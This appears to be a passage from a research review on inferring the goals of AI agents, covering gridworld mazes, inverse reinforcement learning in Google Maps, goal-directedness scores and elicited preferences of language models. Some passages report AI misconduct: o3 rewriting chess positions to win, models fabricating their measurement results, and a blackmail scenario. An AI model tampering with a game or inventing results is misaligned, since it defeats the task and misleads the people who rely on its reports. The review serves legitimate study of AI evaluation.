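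Passing this check would mean little in Arghal and colleagues' main experiment, because the model received a fresh copy of the whole maze at every step. Successive maps could agree just because each one matched the text. A better test would hide parts of the maze, so that the model had to combine its current view with earlier ones. Arghal and colleagues tried partly hidden mazes, but GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps, walking into walls and heading for known dead ends, so they left such mazes for future work.

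## Whether results from small artificial worlds carry over

Arghal and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model than GPT-OSS-20B, on partly hidden mazes. It could see only squares that were within three steps of one it had visited and not blocked from view by a wall. It did not walk into walls, but it still retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next move. An observer could not easily have told from its path whether it lacked the goal or the skill to reach it.

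Full view of the maze is only one of the things that make goals easier to infer in small artificial worlds.

### What a gridworld gives the observer

In Orseau and colleagues' maze, the triangle is the system and everything else is its environment. A deployed language model has no such obvious boundary, because its behaviour also depends on the instructions a company has written for it, the conversation so far, and the software that carries out its actions. If the company instructs it to raise profits, the observer has to decide whether that goal belongs to the system or to its environment. The choice can change the result of Kenton and colleagues' test, as it did for the thermostat and its designers.

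A gridworld's designer knows exactly what each move does. Inverse reinforcement learning needs this information to work out the value of a choice, and outside a simulation the observer has to estimate it. Mistakes can be serious, as when the observer didn't know that the mouse was on ice. If the system can't see everything, the observer also has to work out what the system believes.

An artificial world with four balloons has four possible goals, but someone booking a flight may care about the price, the departure time, the legroom and much else, in any combination. Orseau and colleagues' calculation adds up probabilities over a list of goals, and nobody can write out a complete list for a traveller. MacDermott and colleagues' neural network can search a much larger set, but it may find a reward function that predicts the traveller's choices well and is still wrong.

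A standard search algorithm finds the shortest way through a maze, so the observer can compare every move with the best one. Nobody can compute the best way to run a business, or even to play chess, so the observer has to use a rougher planner and may mistake the planner's limits for facts about the system's goal. If a weak chess program scores a brilliant sacrifice as a blunder, an observer who relies on it will count the move as evidence that the player didn't want to win.

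Finally, in an artificial world the experimenter usually knows the agent's true goal. Shah and colleagues could score their methods because they had chosen the rewards of their simulated people. With real people, the observer can check predictions of later choices or ask others what they think the person wants, but neither reveals directly what the person wants. Researchers can plant a goal in a language model and see whether others find it, as in the auditing studies.

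Amin and Singh proved that experiments can identify an agent's rewards. Arghal and colleagues note that this result requires an agent that sees everything, always chooses optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an experimenter who can design those environments. They think language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Goals at any level of detail

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more detailed one. A tennis player, for example, may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within an hour. If a goal is a list of conditions the player wants to bring about, adding a condition gives a different goal that may fit the same behaviour. Replacing a condition with a related one causes a similar problem. They ask whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the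 legal rights to some.

Ten yes-or-no details give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a goal, but an experimenter who could vary one detail at a time might need only ten tests. Choosing which ten details to test is harder, because nobody can list every way in which two pieces of cheese might differ. An observer who gives more weight to shorter descriptions will favour the vaguer goal until some behaviour counts against it. This gives the observer a default, but it isn't evidence that the mouse doesn't care about the details.

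The details matter most when the observer must predict behaviour in new conditions without knowing which details will vary. In CoinRun, researchers could distinguish reaching the coin from moving right because they had thought to move the coin.

### Agents that respond to each other

Most of the gridworlds described so far contain only one agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice, A and B, in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows where it is, but each can smell the cheese and see which way the other decides to go. Suppose they are competing and A heads away from the cheese. A may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. B's best move depends on which is true, and whether A should bluff depends on how B would respond. The arrows in a causal model of the two mice therefore form a loop, so an observer can no longer calculate probabilities in the usual way, by starting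 with the causes and working forward to their effects.

Game theorists can split such cases into smaller games and find an equilibrium in each, meaning a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing theirs alone. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If each mouse moves left or right ten times, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combined sequences of moves, and with 20 moves each there are about a trillion. An observer could instead model what A believes about B, what A believes B believes about A, and so on, but this also quickly becomes unmanageable. People seem to stop after two or three levels.

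Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model seems too strong. An observer who has watched B long enough to know its policy can treat B as part of the maze and ask which goals A's choices would serve there, without solving the game. This assumes that A understands B, and it fails if B changes its policy in response to A. Grouping agents can also help. Jørgensen and colleagues made good predictions about simulated countries by treating each one as a single agent, even though its citizens were voting against one another.

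### Route preferences in Google Maps

Drivers also affect one another by causing traffic. The route-learning system in Google Maps leaves out most of this effect and uses travel times predicted from past traffic. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the system's model of the world's roads, which has about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, and the actions are turns. The researchers inferred a penalty for every stretch from the trips people had taken, using features such as travel time, distance, speed limit and road surface. The system then recommends the route with the lowest total penalty.

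The researchers tested the system on trips from different dates, and counted a recommendation as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route.

| Method | Driving, worldwide | Two-wheelers, test cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties, such as for U-turns | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 55.6% |

This is a success far outside a toy world, but the observer still had most of the advantages of a gridworld. The boundary was clear, the map showed which turns were possible, and a standard algorithm could find the best route. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so the system also had each driver's destination and had to infer only how drivers weigh one road against another. Some drivers were presumably following the app's earlier advice.

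The researchers did not have the advantage of a known right answer about users' preferences, and they acknowledge that some of the rewards they learned will not reflect what users really want.

In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the system accounted for this by giving that stretch a large positive reward. The reward corrects the map's error and improves the recommendations as much as a real preference would, but taken literally it means that people in Nottingham enjoy driving through the gate.

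Such local corrections may explain much of the improvement. In the nine test cities, the fastest route with penalties was right for 42.7% of drives. Learning better weights for the general features raised this to 45.5%, and learning a separate reward for every stretch of road raised it to 49.3%. Rewards learned in one region worked less well in others, perhaps because drivers' tastes differ or because each region's map has its own errors.

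The size of the world therefore seems to matter less than how much the observer knows about it. If drivers have typed in their destinations, inferring their preferences among 200 million stretches of road can be easier than working out what a mouse wants in a nine-square maze.

Researchers have also used inverse planning as a theory of how people understand one another. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* cites Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) as an application in cognitive science. If a program's inferences agree with people's judgements, that is evidence about how people attribute goals, but, as with Evans and colleagues' imaginary walkers, it doesn't show that the attributions are correct.

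### Effort and ability in language models

Researchers can give a language model a goal in its prompt and then measure how hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Their measure is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

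so a model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of up to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Averaging nine measurements reduces this to about 3%. They tested how accurately the model could measure in a separate task, where it only had to estimate the height of one block, and then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's real ones 16.5 cm. The score is the real towers' gain over random divided by the simulated towers' gain, which is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

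Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what it could have built.

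The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, and mostly kept that order in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just about one task. The score also did not simply reflect ability, since GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build.

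A low score need not mean that a model pursues its goals weakly. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. A model with that aim would stop measuring early, however strongly it pursued its goals as a whole. The score therefore reflects only how strongly the model pursues the goal in the prompt. It is also accurate only if the model makes a full effort in the small tasks. If the model were careless there too, it would seem less able than it is, and so more goal-directed.

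These experiments use a real language model instead of the artificial agent, but the world is still small and artificial. Everitt and colleagues say researchers should ideally measure goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. They had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the results of their own measurements. Current models may well behave differently.

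### Preferences that depend on the question

When the prompt contains no goal, an observer can ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and Mazeika and colleagues put each question in both orders. They then gave every outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit

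P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 1 for the parrot and 0 for the property rights, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

A model that answered at random would have circular preferences (x over y, y over z, and z over x) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

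Some of these values would be alarming. From choices about saving different numbers of people, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They assumed that the utility of saving N people from a country is

U(N) = a × ln N + b

with a and b fitted separately for each country. An exchange rate of ten to one means that one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives. In other words, GPT-4o favoured one Japanese person over one American as strongly as it favoured ten Americans over one.

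Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries. When they offered four answers, each favouring one country or the other, the model again valued some countries' people more highly, although Khan and colleagues scored the answers differently. When they added a neutral answer, the model chose "No preference" for every pair.

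It is unclear which of these results shows what GPT-4o really prefers. If it had no leaning at all, its forced choices should have balanced out once the researchers averaged over both orders, and they did not. But the leaning may only be a way of breaking ties. Someone who has to name a number between one and ten may often say seven without caring about seven. By the criterion in *Real Patterns*, the ranking of countries is a real pattern in GPT-4o's forced choices, but that gives little reason to expect the same ranking when the model is free not to choose.

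Removing the neutral answer arguably changes the question, but Khan and colleagues also made changes that should not have mattered. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. In another experiment, asking models to explain their reasoning before rating job applicants' cover letters changed which cultural style they rated higher.

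Arghal and colleagues made comparable changes to their mazes, rotating them, reflecting them, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how well GPT-OSS-20B moved. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is indirect, but it seems that a goal given to a model in a maze can be measured more consistently than an opinion it gives in a survey.

### Goals, roles and instructions

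Psychologists had similar trouble with chimpanzees. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares some recent claims about the intentions of language models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers didn't work out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

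Summerfield and colleagues say that many studies of language models also lack a proper comparison. One study reported that models cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A model that is bad at chess would also make unexpected moves.

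They also suggest testing whether a disturbing result still appears when the story is harmless. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better, and wavers between the two. Nobody would call this sinister. If the model wavers just as much when the second option is blackmail, the experiment may have shown how it handles conflicting information rather than that it has a malicious goal. It would still be unwise to trust such a model with other people's secrets.

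Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. This comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model will keep the same goals in a different role. It is less reassuring about the model's current role, because the model's actions may have real effects, unlike an actor's staged violence. A model playing an investor may have access to a real bank account, and the investor's goals may be the best guide to what it will buy.

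Whether those goals also belong to the model depends on what it takes to have a goal. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view doesn't require the system to be conscious or intelligent. An interpretationist could therefore say that the model really wants to make money while it plays the investor.

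Several interpretations may explain a chatbot's behaviour equally well. When GPT-4o says that it has no preference between countries, its goal may be to treat people equally or to give answers that people approve of. It may also have neither goal and just follow a learned rule for questions about nationality. To separate the first two explanations, a researcher could have it talk to someone who clearly hopes it will favour one country. A model that aims for approval should then favour that country more often than one that aims to treat people equally. Asking about cities instead of countries might reveal a narrow rule.

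Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key requirements of several philosophical theories of representation. But a model could represent Japan and the United States well without being disposed to favour either. Khan and colleagues' results concern dispositions, and suggest that some of them disappear when the question is reworded.

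### What would show that a method carries over

A researcher could start with a gridworld maze in which a method works and remove one simplification at a time, for example by hiding part of the maze, then adding a second agent, then allowing many more goals. If the method stopped working, the reason would be fairly clear. Moving straight from a maze to a chatbot removes several simplifications at once, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

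The researcher should also choose the system's boundary, the list of goals and the wording of the prompts before seeing any results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such choices in advance and having people try to overturn the findings.

The method would then have to make correct predictions where a more mundane explanation makes different ones. Suppose a proposed goal correctly predicts 90 of a model's next 100 choices between two options, while the rule "follow the latest instruction" correctly predicts 88. If the two explanations disagreed about only ten of those choices, the goal was right about six and the rule about four, which could easily be luck. It would be much more convincing if the researcher designed 100 new choices on which the explanations disagreed, and the goal correctly predicted 90 of them.

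Someone other than the researcher should plant goals in some of the test models and keep them secret, so that the right answer is known. Other test models should be ordinary ones, because Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that tools can succeed by detecting traces of the planting. For the ordinary models, the researcher could check only predictions, including how the model will behave after someone changes its instructions or tools.

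Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying goal-directed behaviour in a realistic simulation with many agents. They compare this to training pilots in a simulator. They concede that people keep changing how they use language models, so a simulation that is realistic today may not stay that way.
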